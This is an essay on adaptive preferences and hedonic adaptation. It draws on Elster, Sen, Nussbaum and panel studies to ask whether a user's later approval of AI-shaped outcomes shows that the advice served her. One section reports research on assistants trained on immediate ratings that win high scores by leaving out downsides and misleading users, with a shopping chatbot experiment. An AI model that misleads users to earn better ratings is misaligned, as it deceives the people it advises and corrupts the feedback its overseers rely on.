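# Adaptive preferences and the evidential value of later approval

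## Why might someone approve of an outcome that did not serve them?

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes in response to the options she had or what happened to her. Philosophers and economists study these preferences because people in bad circumstances sometimes say they are content. Scholars disagree about whether anything is wrong with a preference that arose this way. The dispute matters whenever someone treats later approval (a person's favourable judgment of an outcome after living with it) as evidence that the outcome was good for her. Some AI researchers now propose training AI systems on roughly this kind of judgment.

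Suppose Ruth is offered a better-paid job in a city far from her friends and family. She describes her situation to an AI assistant, which recommends the job, and she takes it. A year later, the company that makes the assistant asks her how the advice turned out, and she says she is glad she went. Her move is an AI-shaped outcome, meaning a result in someone's life that an AI system's advice, selection or action helped bring about. If the company uses her answer to train or evaluate the assistant, the answer is hindsight feedback, meaning a rating from someone who already knows the consequences of the system's output. If the move did not serve her, her gladness is false approval, even if she sincerely feels it.

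At least six things could explain why she is glad:

- The move was good for her. The work suits her, the money has removed some worries, and her gladness reflects this.
- Her feelings adapted. Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the emotional effect of a lasting change in circumstances. Ruth was lonely for the first few months, and the loneliness wore off although she still has nobody nearby whom she would call in an emergency.
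- She reduced the discomfort of doubt. It is unpleasant to suspect that one gave up a good life by mistake, particularly when the decision is hard to undo, so she went over the reasons for moving and stopped going over the reasons against.
- She stopped wanting the life she left. This could be resignation, which is ceasing to want or hope for something because it seems unattainable. It could also be sour grapes, which is downgrading an option because it is out of reach: she now holds that her home town was always dull.
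- She is attached to the friends she made. Attachment is valuing particular people, projects or traits that exist in one's life only because of the outcome. Ruth cannot wish the move away without wishing those friends out of her life.
- She uses the rating scale differently. Under scale recalibration, a person comes to mean something else by a given rating while the life she rates stays the same. Her "8 out of 10" may describe a year that she would once have called a 6.

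Several of these could be true of Ruth at once. The company hopes to learn that the first is true, but the other five do not imply that the move was a mistake, because people also get used to right decisions and rationalise them.

In *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022) collected eight explanations of adaptation from the literature. These include changed aspirations, a reordering of activities and interests, and norms of modesty or gratitude, which could lead Ruth to give a kind answer to a polite question. They argue that psychologists have modelled adaptation too closely on the senses, as if people got used to unemployment the way their eyes get used to the dark. Their own account separates having a sensation, noticing it, judging it and stating the judgment. If Ruth no longer complains about the traffic under her bedroom window, she may have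 stopped noticing the noise, she may notice it but no longer mind, or she may mind it but no longer say so. She may also have moved her bed to the back room. Klausen and colleagues count such avoidance as a process of adaptation, though it improves her nights and nobody would call it a distortion.

### Feeling, judgment and preference

The word "glad" covers three things that a survey could ask about separately. The first is a feeling, such as how cheerful or lonely Ruth was yesterday or over the past month. The second is a judgment of her life, which researchers usually measure by asking how satisfied she is with it as a whole. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) treats life satisfaction as a cognitive judgment of this sort. The third is a preference between the actual outcome and an alternative, such as whether she would take the job again or would exchange the past year for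 a year at home.

The answers can conflict. Ruth might feel flat most evenings and still judge that her life is going well, because she cares more about her career than her evenings. She might be satisfied with her life and still wish she had stayed. Or she might be unhappier than before and still refuse the exchange because of one friend.

The explanations of her gladness differ in what they mainly change. Hedonic adaptation in the narrow sense changes her feeling, the wish to be rid of doubt changes her judgment, and resignation, sour grapes and attachment change her preference. Scale recalibration can change the number she reports without changing any of these. This sorting is rough, because feelings, judgments and preferences affect one another. Klausen and colleagues point out that someone who judges that unemployment has made her life worse is likely to feel worse as a result. They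 therefore doubt that affective and cognitive well-being are as separate as researchers usually assume.

The preference question looks like the right one for the company to ask, since it is the only one of the three that mentions the alternative. Ruth could give a high satisfaction score even if she would have given an equally high one had she stayed at home. But she has no experience of that year at home, and her answer about it may depend on when the company asks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the claim that people's stated preferences about an experience depend on when they are asked.

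### What it means for an outcome to serve someone

An outcome serves a person, roughly, if her life goes better for her with it than without it. Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it, and they disagree about what it consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out three standard families of theory. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person even if she does not want or enjoy them. The philosopher L. W. Sumner developed a further view, that well-being is satisfaction with one's life, provided that the satisfaction is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous.

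The test for false approval depends on which of these theories one assumes. A hedonist would compare Ruth's pleasures and pains over the whole period with those she would have had at home. If her loneliness really has faded, that is a gain for her, even though it faded through habit. The hedonist worries that Ruth might say she enjoys her life when she does not. On Sumner's view, her considered satisfaction nearly settles the matter, and the remaining question is whether she was informed and free enough for it to count as her own. An objective list theorist who includes friendship would count the friends she lost against the move, even if she never thinks about them, and the new ones in its favour.

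The answer is least settled under desire theories, because a move can change what a person wants. In Derek Parfit's addiction case, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a drug produces a strong desire for itself every morning. Taking it gives no pleasure, going without it causes severe suffering, and the supply is free and certain. If well-being were the number of satisfied desires in a life, the addict would be better off for starting, since he acquires and satisfies a new desire each day. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, or count only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed. Suppose that Ruth's new job gave her a new taste for status and now supplies the status. The move has served her if we count satisfied desires, but it may not have if what matters is what she wanted for her life as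 a whole before she left.

Van der Deijl (2017), in *The Measurement of Wellbeing in Economics*, draws distinctions that also apply to this case. He challenges the claim, common in happiness research, that people's reports of happiness or satisfaction measure their well-being. Critics of that claim point to people who live in deprivation and call themselves happy, and he finds two separate arguments in their work. The first is that these people are happy but not well off, so happiness and well-being must be different things. The second is that they are not happy and only report that they are, so the reports are bad evidence of happiness itself. Another reply is that nothing has gone wrong, because a person who comes to want less and is happier for it has improved her life, as Stoic, Epicurean and Buddhist writers have long taught.

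Van der Deijl thinks the argument from mistaken reports is the more serious threat. He objects that the other argument assumes its conclusion, because anyone who believes that well-being is happiness will see no reason to deny that happy but deprived people are doing well. This seems right as a reply to someone who uses such people to refute happiness theories. It has less force against an objective list theorist, who has other grounds for her list and only applies it to them. Mistaken reports are a problem for nearly everyone, since almost any theory gives some weight to how a person feels or how satisfied she is, and we usually learn both from the person herself. Van der Deijl quotes the philosopher Daniel Haybron on one source of these mistakes, which is that people adjust the scales on which they rate their experience, and this can hide a lasting change in how they feel.

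Later approval still has some value as evidence. Taylor argues in *Adaptation and the Measurement of Well-Being* (2014) that, on any plausible theory of well-being, adaptation will sometimes distort people's reports of their well-being, but that it does not invalidate those reports and sometimes affects how well a person's life actually goes. How much of it counts as distortion depends on the theory.

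### Why developers ask later at all

If later approval is this hard to interpret, a company might prefer to ask Ruth to rate the advice on the day she gets it. Most companies do something similar. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training AI assistants, developers collect people's ratings or comparisons of a model's outputs and train the model to produce outputs that would score well. The rater usually judges the conversation before anyone knows what came of it. On that day Ruth can tell whether the advice was clear and sounded sensible, but not whether her new manager is a bully.

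Her rating then depends on a forecast, and much of the information behind that forecast has just come from the assistant. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the central weakness of immediate ratings. A model can earn a higher score by improving the outcome or by making the user more optimistic about it, and the two look the same when the user gives the rating. A model trained on such scores will tend to learn whichever is easier. An assistant that left out the long hours and the high rents would get a high rating from Ruth that afternoon.

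Researchers tested this on shopping advice with 200 online participants. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features were hidden. Participants questioned a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the item. For a chatbot trained on immediate feedback from a larger language model that stood in for human raters, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 once the outcome was known. The regret rate, measured by the choice to keep or return, was 64%. The researchers also scored each decision, giving 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, and a positive score for buying one that met it, with higher scores for prices closer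 to that of the cheapest suitable option. The average score was −0.16, lower than the 0 participants would have received for buying nothing.

The immediate ratings showed almost none of this. A second chatbot, trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes, got an immediate rating of 3.69, slightly below the 3.74 of the chatbot that had misled people. A developer with only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. After the outcome, its average rating was 3.71 and its regret rate was 23%.

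However, shopping for a television is an easy case for later judgment. The buyers learned a single checkable fact within the same session, so they had no time to grow fond of the television, lose interest in 8K resolution or forget what they had asked for. The new information is by far the most likely reason their ratings fell.

Ruth's year is different because waiting affects her answer in two ways. She learns about the manager, the rent and how often she gets home. Her preferences also have time to adapt, so she may no longer want what she wanted when she asked for advice. Both effects grow with the delay, up to a point, and a single rating at the end of the year combines them. Adaptation doesn't always increase approval. If the move was a great improvement, Ruth may have got used to it, and her rating may understate how much the advice helped her.

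If Ruth's preferences had changed only because she learned things, the company could reasonably treat her later answer as better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly say that when people are discovering what they want, an AI system can aim at the preferences they would have with more information. But they note that preferences also change through adaptation, drift, reflection and deliberate choice, and they see no obvious way to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, also notes that preferences are adaptive and doubts that they are a reliable guide to what people really want. An early rating from Ruth would have largely avoided this problem, but she would have given it before she knew how the job turned out.

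## What did Elster, Sen and Nussbaum mean by adaptive preferences?

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave adaptive preferences their name in the essay *Sour grapes* (1982) and the book *Sour Grapes* (1983). He criticized the version of utilitarianism that judges a policy by how far it gives people what they want. Elster asked why anyone should use that standard if people tend to want only what they can get.

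Elster's example is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Suppose someone fences off the vine. A utilitarian who consults the fox's wants will find no loss of welfare, because the fox did not want the grapes. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he would never get them, so his preferences are a poor justification for the fence. Ruth's case is similar. The company would like to cite her preference for the city to support the advice that put her there, but she may prefer the city because she lives there.

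### A process behind the fox's back

Elster objects to only some of the wants that fit a person's circumstances. A Stoic or a Buddhist who trains himself to want less also ends up wanting what he can have, but he does it through what Elster calls character planning, which means deciding what wants one would like to have and deliberately working to acquire them. Elster's chapter on the fox opens with a remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about the grapes. The fox did not plan to stop wanting grapes. A causal process that works behind his back, in Elster's phrase, changed what he wants, and he does not know that this is why he stopped wanting them.

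The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later criticised Elster's account. Her *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2000) describes several other changes that he distinguishes from adaptation, beginning with learning. Someone who changes her mind because of experience is unlikely to change it back, whereas adaptive preferences reverse easily. Elster's example is a person who prefers city life while in the city and country life while in the country. If Ruth is like this, the company can infer little from her gladness except where she lives.

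Elster distinguishes adaptation from precommitment, in which a person narrows her own options on purpose. Ruth might sell her flat at home so that a bad week could not tempt her back, because she already wants to stay in the city. In adaptation, the restriction produces the wish. Wishful thinking changes how a person sees her situation but not what she wants, as when Ruth still wants a short commute and persuades herself that hers is short. Elster also distinguishes adaptation from desires that someone else induces by deliberate manipulation. An assistant that talked Ruth into caring about status would have changed her preferences, but not through adaptation in his sense.

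The fable blurs the line between adaptation and wishful thinking. A fox who believes that sweet grapes are sour is mistaken about the grapes, and he may like sweet grapes as much as ever. His case is closer to wishful thinking. In a clear case of adaptation, the fox would stop liking sweet grapes. Nussbaum doubts that desire and perception can be separated so neatly, because to desire something is partly to see it as good.

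### Elster's condition

Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, observes that Elster normally starts from the economist's apparatus of preferences and feasible sets and departs from it in limited ways. A feasible set contains the options a person can actually choose. Elster's formal condition on autonomous preferences uses the same apparatus. If P₁ and P₂ are a person's strict preferences when she faces feasible sets S₁ and S₂ respectively, there should be no two options x and y such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x. That is, a change in what she can get should not reverse a strict preference between two options, though it may turn a strict preference into indifference or indifference into a strict preference.

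Suppose that the fox can have grapes, blackberries or nothing, and ranks them in that order. Then the vine grows out of his reach, which leaves him with blackberries or nothing. These are some of the rankings he might now have:

| New ranking | Elster's condition |
|---|---|
| Grapes, then blackberries, then nothing | Met: he still wants what he cannot have |
| Grapes and blackberries level, then nothing | Met: a preference has weakened into indifference |
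| Blackberries, then grapes, then nothing | Broken: he has reversed grapes and blackberries |
| Blackberries, then nothing, then grapes | Broken twice: he would now refuse the grapes |

The condition is lenient, since it allows the second row, where the fox has lost his preference for grapes simply because they are out of reach. An observer who sees only the rankings may also find violations where there was no adaptation. For example, the fox might move from the original ranking to the last row after tasting a fallen grape on the day the vine grew too high and learning that it really was sour.

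We could separate these explanations by bringing the vine back within reach. A fox who had adapted would probably want the grapes again, and a fox who had tasted one would not. For Ruth, the equivalent would be the offer of an equally good job in her home town. This test is only a rule of thumb, because she might refuse the job to stay near a friend she has made in the city. Her refusal would then look irreversible, as learning does, even though she had learned nothing about which city suits her.

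Elster also proposed a simpler check, which Nussbaum quotes from the essay. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it and is free not to do it, then necessity cannot have shaped her want. This supports Ruth's gladness if she really could go home. But if she cannot go home, it does not follow that her preference for the city is adaptive, since she might have preferred it anyway.

Elster also suggests that when a person wants things she is not free to do, this is a sign of her autonomy, because it shows that her wants have not simply shrunk to fit her options. On this view, Ruth's answer is more credible if she says that she is glad she went but still wishes she could have dinner with her sister on Sundays. The company should be more worried if she misses nothing. Either answer is weak evidence, though, because she could keep one impossible wish and lose ten others.

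### Sen: contentment as a bad measure

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen came to the subject through poverty and the position of women. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he describes deprived people who are used to inequality, do not know that things could change, or have resigned themselves to fate. He says it makes good sense for them to take pleasure in "small mercies" and to limit their desires to what seems feasible, since this spares them much disappointment.

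Sen objects to economists who measure how well a person is doing by her pleasure or the satisfaction of her desires. Unlike Elster, he does not fault the person's reasoning. An underfed and overworked woman may score quite well on either measure. Sen thinks this is a problem for utilitarians, not for people who insist that she is deprived.

Sen proposes to look at what people are able to do and be, which he calls their capabilities. His examples include being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness and early death, reading and writing, and appearing in public without shame. The ability to be happy can also count, but he refuses to measure all the other capabilities by it.

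Some of Sen's evidence does not depend on what women say about their own welfare. When he was writing, Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while the less developed countries as a group had 97. He calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched the African average. He connects this shortfall with inequalities between men and women, including how families divide food and medical care. Yet observers had often noted that a typical woman in rural India, if asked about her own welfare, would either find the question unintelligible or answer it for her whole family. Some scholars concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such societies. Sen replies that severe inequalities often last because the people at the bottom accept them, so a lack of complaint is not evidence that there is no inequality.

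Sen adds that this acceptance can make the deprivation worse. He treats the household as a bargaining problem. A husband and wife both do better with some arrangement than with none, but their interests conflict over which one. If one of them values her own well-being less, he expects that the arrangement will tend to be less favourable to her. For example, a woman who thinks only about whether the family has enough rice will not ask how much of it she gets herself. The result also affects the next round of bargaining, because the person who does badly now often gets less education and less paid work, and so would be worse off if the arrangement broke down. Sen therefore treats people's perceptions as important causes of how they fare, but denies that those perceptions settle what is good for them.

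### The widows near Calcutta

Sen's best-known evidence that self-reports mislead comes from a health survey. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health questioned people in an area near Calcutta, including many widows and widowers. This is probably the survey that Lal and Seal (1949) published as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. In Nussbaum's account of Sen's figures, 45.6% of the widowers ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen regards as the more subjective of the two. He concluded that "quiet acceptance of deprivation and bad fate" reduces the dissatisfaction people express.

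The figures record only what people said about their health. To support the further claim that the widows were really in worse health, Nussbaum points out that Indian widows tend to be especially deprived of health care and food. She also notes that privileged people get used to being looked after and may be unusually discontented when the person who did it is gone, and a widower has often lost that person. Some of the gap could therefore come from widowers who complained a lot, but we can't tell from the survey how much. The widows may also have reserved "indifferent" for something worse than the widowers had in mind, which would be scale recalibration.

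In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) used data from India to test the general claim that disadvantaged people fail to notice and report their illnesses. They took Sen to have encouraged this view. If this failure were the main influence on the answers, people with little education should report no more illness than highly educated people, and perhaps less. But people with no education reported more ill health than the most educated on all four measures: any self-reported illness, sickness in the past 15 days, sickness in the past year, and poor self-rated health. The researchers concluded that such reports deserve more trust than they usually get.

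This is good evidence against the claim that deprivation reverses which group reports more illness, but it does not rule out that deprived people under-report. If 40% of uneducated people and 20% of educated people were ill, and the uneducated reported three quarters of their illness while the educated reported all of theirs, a survey would find rates of 30% and 20%. It would rank the groups correctly but miss half of the difference between them. Subramanian and colleagues also compared people by education, while Sen's example compared widows with widowers, and a woman's resignation to her lot may not be closely related to her schooling.

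People can also under-report illness for reasons unrelated to acceptance. Vellakkal, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Socioeconomic inequalities in non-communicable diseases prevalence in India*, point out that unequal access to health care biases self-reported data on long-term diseases. A man who has never seen a doctor can't report a diagnosis of high blood pressure, however dissatisfied he is with his health. So the bias depends partly on the question. People can notice for themselves whether they were sick last week, and Sen's worry applies more strongly to questions like "Is your health good?", where they have to decide what counts as good.

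### Nussbaum: preferences that never formed

Nussbaum builds her account around Indian women she interviewed. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something women had to put up with. She did not think of it as a violation of her rights. Vasanti eventually left him. In a later lecture, Nussbaum (2012) tells how Vasanti earned a small income from sewing and borrowed money from her brothers for a machine, but disliked depending on them. She repaid them with a loan she got with the help of the Self-Employed Women's Association, an Indian NGO. By the time of Nussbaum's book, she was helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

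Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and did not promote them. At home she did all the housework and supported the children from her wages, while her husband spent his earnings on himself. She did not protest about any of this and, as Nussbaum describes her, did not regard it as wrong, just as the way things were. Yet she was not generally meek, and Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her own bodily integrity.

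Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy, because they knew no other way of living. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum reports that they were happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back. But they had become more discontented as things improved, so someone who tracked their satisfaction might have concluded that the programme had failed.

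Nussbaum says such women had to realise that their situation was bad and, separately, that they had a right to a better one. Vasanti already knew the first, while Jayamma and the women in Andhra Pradesh had to learn both. These cases don't look much like that of the fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave them up. Jayamma had not longed for promotion and then talked herself out of it. Nussbaum credits Sen with seeing that lifelong habit and lack of information can keep a preference from forming at all, and she thinks this covers most of the interesting cases involving women.

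Nussbaum criticizes Elster for condemning too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and other children want to be basketball stars or to fly like birds. Most of them drop these wishes when they see that they can't have them. They don't plan this change, and it has the same structure as the fox's change of mind about the grapes, but it usually does them good. Elster had in mind people who did not aspire to political equality under feudalism. Nussbaum argues that he needs a theory of what people are entitled to, which he does not supply, to explain why their adjustment was bad and the would-be basketball player's was not.

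Nussbaum lists central capabilities that every government should secure for its citizens, such as literacy, political liberties and bodily integrity. In her view, a society choosing its basic principles should give no weight to a habitual preference to go without one of these, but should count an equally habitual preference to have one. She therefore discounts a preference when the person has come to accept the lack of something they are owed, not simply because habit produced it.

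Nussbaum considers the objection that she is telling other women what to want. She answers that her list concerns what people are able to do, and that they may decline to do it. Her example is Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil but fiercely opposed a campaign to make veiling compulsory. Nussbaum also rejects what she calls platonism, the view that people's desires are irrelevant to what is good for them, and gives desire a supporting role. Women who learn to read are delighted by it and do not want to return to illiteracy, and she says that none of the changes in her stories could plausibly happen in reverse. She borrows Elster's idea that when preferences change in only one direction, the change looks like the result of learning.

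That argument uses later approval as evidence, but it's less secure than the rest of her case. Nussbaum raises the objection that any political system could be justified by the desires it has produced. People also refuse to go back for reasons other than learning, as Ruth might because of her friends. And when Nussbaum considers women in Iran who seemed to campaign for restrictions after living without them, she replies that they probably did not foresee or want the repression that followed. This may be true, but if she can dismiss approval that goes against the list as ignorance and count approval in its favour as learning, her conclusions depend mostly on the list rather than on the approval.

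### A contented person who never had an alternative

Suppose that Jayamma had been asked about her job before anyone suggested that a kiln might promote women, and had said that she was satisfied with it. Elster's account gives little basis for calling her satisfaction adaptive. If adaptation requires that a person first wanted what she could not have, as Nussbaum reads him, her satisfaction is not adaptive. His formal condition might still apply if we ask how she would rank the two jobs once the kiln promoted women. She would violate it if she ranked the better job below her own while she could not get it, and above her own once she could. But if she has never thought about the better job, she has no earlier ranking to reverse. Her lack of freedom doesn't show that her satisfaction is adaptive either, and Elster could say at most that nobody has yet ruled it out.

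For Sen, Jayamma's satisfaction can be sincere and still be poor evidence of her wages, workload or health, which an observer can check without asking how she feels. Her lack of an alternative is part of her deprivation, because capabilities include what a person could do. Nussbaum would add that Jayamma's satisfaction does not weaken her claim to equal treatment at work. If the kiln began to promote women and Jayamma turned down a promotion, Nussbaum would respect her choice.

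Elster would be suspicious if Ruth began to find her home town dull at about the time she gave up hope of returning. Sen would want to know about her health, her hours and whether she takes part in the life of her new city. Nussbaum might see nothing wrong if the move took away nothing on the list, because Ruth's fading wish for her old life would then resemble the young Nussbaum's wish to sing opera. Many of the decisions that people bring to an AI assistant, such as which of two decent jobs to take, involve no basic entitlement. For these, Nussbaum's list gives no reason to discount approval like Ruth's, but also no assurance that the advice was good.

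## How far do people get used to what happens to them?

Ruth may be glad that she moved partly because she got used to the city. Whether this is likely depends on how quickly and completely people get used to things. In 1971, the psychologists Brickman and Campbell proposed that people live on a "hedonic treadmill", where events make them happier or unhappier for a while before they return to about where they started. If this were true of all events, the company would learn almost nothing from Ruth's answer after a few years, since she would be about as happy after a bad move as after a good one.

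The evidence most often cited for the treadmill is a 1978 study by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, who compared lottery winners and people paralysed in accidents with a control group. The paralysed people were less satisfied with their lives than the controls, and the difference was statistically significant. The winners were more satisfied than the controls, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. The groups were tiny, so the test could easily have missed a real benefit of winning. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that the study did not show that lottery winners are no happier than anyone else or that paraplegics are as happy as able-bodied people, though many writers say it showed both.

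The main problem, which a larger sample would not have solved, is that a cross-section (a comparison of different people at one point in time) can't show change. To show adaptation, researchers need to know how satisfied the same people were before the event, soon after it and later. Clark, Diener and colleagues explain in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* how a cross-section could mislead. Outgoing people may be more likely to take up activities that cause spinal injuries, and they may also have been happier than average to begin with. If a group of them would have rated their lives at 8 out of 10 before their accidents and now rate them at 7, which is also the control group's average, they will appear to have recovered completely even though they have lost a point.

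### Following the same people for years

Researchers now mostly use panel surveys, which interview the same people every year. Clark, Diener and colleagues used more than 130,000 interviews from a large German panel, conducted from 1984 to 2003. Each year people rated their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The researchers studied marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child, being laid off and unemployment. They compared each person's satisfaction before and after the event, with separate estimates for the first year after it, the second year and so on, up to five years or more. The effect of marriage, for example, should eventually be zero if people adapt to it completely, and about as large in the fifth year as in the first if they don't adapt at all.

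The results were consistent with complete adaptation to five of the six events. The exception was unemployment, where people who stayed unemployed showed little sign of getting used to it. Richard Lucas, a psychologist who worked on the study, told VOA about similar work in which people returned to their original level of happiness within two years of marrying.

"Consistent with complete adaptation" is a weaker claim than "complete", especially for the rarer events. Only 123 men and 377 women in the German panel were widowed while taking part. With so few people, the long-run estimate could be close to zero by chance even if widowhood did lasting harm. Lucas has elsewhere reported lasting changes in happiness after the death of a spouse. Researchers also disagree about divorce. Clark and colleagues report that Lucas applied a different statistical method to the same German panel and found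 only partial adaptation, while Gardner and Oswald found in British data that people ended up more satisfied than before they divorced.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as "before", because satisfaction often starts to change well ahead of the event. For this reason, the German study also estimated effects for the four years leading up to it. If a failing marriage makes someone miserable for two years before the divorce, the divorce will look like a benefit when satisfaction afterwards is compared with the last of those years, but it may look like a loss when compared with the year before the trouble began. Similarly, if Ruth asked the assistant for advice at the end of a bad year at work, she could be happier now than she was then and still less happy than she usually was at home.

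### Disability

Oswald and Powdthavee studied people in a British panel who became too disabled to work, 61 of whom had answered the survey for at least five consecutive years. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average satisfaction of these 61 was about 4.8 in each of the two years before they became disabled, 3.7 in the year it happened and 4.1 two years later. They had regained about 0.4 of the 1.1 points they lost. These averages are imprecise, but the pattern was similar in a still smaller group disabled by accidents, whose satisfaction fell by nearly two points and recovered slightly more than half of that within two years.

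The researchers then used the whole panel and adjusted for such things as income, age and education. They called people moderately disabled if they could still do housework, climb stairs, dress themselves and walk for ten minutes, and severely disabled if they could not do at least one of these. They estimated the effects using two statistical models:

| Disability and model | Effect in the first year | Effect after three earlier years of disability | Adaptation |
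|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, fixed effects | −0.41 | −0.20 | About half |
| Severe, fixed effects | −0.60 | −0.41 | About a third |
| Moderate, random effects | −0.63 | −0.77 | None |
| Severe, random effects | −0.96 | −1.06 | None |

A fixed-effects model compares each person only with herself in other years. A random-effects model also uses differences between people, which is a problem if people who stay disabled for a long time were less satisfied before they became disabled. The model may then attribute some of that earlier dissatisfaction to the length of the disability, which would hide any adaptation. The people who later became disabled were less satisfied than the average Briton beforehand. This is a reason to prefer the fixed-effects estimates, but they are not very stable. When Oswald and Powdthavee used only people who had stayed in the panel throughout, estimated adaptation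 to severe disability rose to more than 60%, and they could no longer rule out complete adaptation to moderate disability.

Lucas used the same British panel and the German one and concluded that people hardly adapt to disability. He followed 679 people in one panel for an average of about seven years after they became disabled, and 272 in the other for about five. Oswald and Powdthavee think the disagreement probably comes from his statistical method, which resembles a random-effects model, but say they could not resolve it entirely.

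Later British data confirm that the initial effect can be large. In a doctoral thesis using a survey that ran from 2009 to 2018, Poole (2022) found that severe short-term disabilities lowered satisfaction by around half a point on a 7-point scale in the year they began.

Even if satisfaction recovers, the cause may not be hedonic adaptation. Some people's health improves. A blind person may learn to read Braille and rate her life higher because she can read again. Oswald and Powdthavee tried to limit the effect of improving health by studying only people who continued to report a disability. They also note that some of these people will have been getting worse, which would lower their ratings.

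### Poverty and lottery prizes

If Sen is right to worry that poor people become content with their poverty, life satisfaction should recover after someone becomes poor. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, tested this with data on almost 54,000 people in Germany from 1985 to 2012. They counted someone as poor if her household income, adjusted for household size, was less than 60% of the national median. Someone just below this line rated her life about 0.14 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than when she was not poor. At half the poverty-line income, the gap was about 0.35 points, roughly as large as the drop after separating from a partner.

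To look for adaptation, the researchers followed 8,115 people from the time they first fell into poverty. Satisfaction was about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower in the first year and stayed about that much lower in nearly every later year. The main exception was that women who had been poor for five years or more recovered part of the loss. This recovery came from women who were at least 60 when they became poor, and the researchers suggest that it could be linked to widowhood. Because people could have been getting used to poverty while becoming poorer, and the two effects could cancel out, the researchers also adjusted for how poor people were each year. The pattern stayed the same, as it did when they left out people who had escaped from poverty quickly.

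These results count against the idea that people soon become content with whatever income they have, but they don't cover the people Sen worried about most, those living in long-standing deprivation. Because the German study tracked people from before they became poor, it excluded anyone who was already poor at their first interview. Few of the people it followed stayed poor for long. Among women, fewer than 300 of about 4,600 spells of poverty lasted five years or more. Someone who remembers being better off can compare her life with that past, but Jayamma had no such standard because she had never known a kiln that promoted women.

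Other changes in income seem to have different effects. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work by Di Tella and others on the same German panel, which found that people adapted completely to changes in income within four years but did not adapt to changes in the prestige of their occupation. They note that falls into poverty were probably only a small share of those income changes.

Studies of income are hard to interpret because people who get richer or poorer also differ in many other ways. Lotteries largely avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the money. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, analysed 3,362 survey responses from Swedish lottery players, given 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won small prizes or nothing. The invitation letter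 did not mention lotteries, to avoid influencing the answers.

For every $100,000 won, life satisfaction was 0.037 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation was 1.93 points on a scale from 0 to 10, so if the effect grows in proportion to the prize, someone who won $500,000 would rate her life about a third of a point higher. The researchers found no sign that this gain faded. Among players who had won at least 11 years earlier, the gain was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000, slightly larger than in the whole group. But the estimated effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large as the effect on life satisfaction, and the researchers could not distinguish them from zero.

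This fits the distinction between feeling and judgment. A winner may judge correctly that her life is more secure and still feel much as she did before on an ordinary day. However, the survey began five years after the win, so it would not show an early rise in happiness that faded after two years. Early and late winners may also differ in other ways, since the researchers did not assign the year of winning at random.

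### What does a patient mean by "7"?

All of these studies use self-reported ratings. When someone's rating recovers, she may feel better, or she may have changed how she uses the scale. The published averages don't show how much of the 0.4 points that the newly disabled Britons regained was real improvement and how much was a change in what they meant by the numbers.

Researchers disagree most sharply about how far people adapt when seriously ill people report good lives. Riis and colleagues studied patients with kidney failure who were on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood. They measured mood by momentary assessment, asking people how they felt at that moment as they went about their lives. According to Oswald and Powdthavee, the study found little evidence that the patients were less happy than healthy people, and Riis and colleagues suggested that the patients had adapted.

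A patient who rates her life as a whole may silently make allowances for her illness, but she has less reason to do this when asked whether she feels cheerful now. Years of illness could still change how cheerful she has to feel to call herself "very cheerful". The study also compared patients with healthy people, so it can't show how happy the patients were before their kidneys failed. The study of lottery winners and accident victims has the same weakness.

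Oswald and Powdthavee consider the same objection to their own results. They imagine a disabled person thinking, "I guess I am a happy 7, bearing in mind that I am disabled". They doubt that this explains the recovery, because people with long-standing disabilities still gave lower ratings than others. If disabled people had fully adjusted their scales, this gap should have disappeared. This is a good reply to the claim that they recalibrate completely, but it doesn't rule out partial recalibration, which would reduce the gap without closing it.

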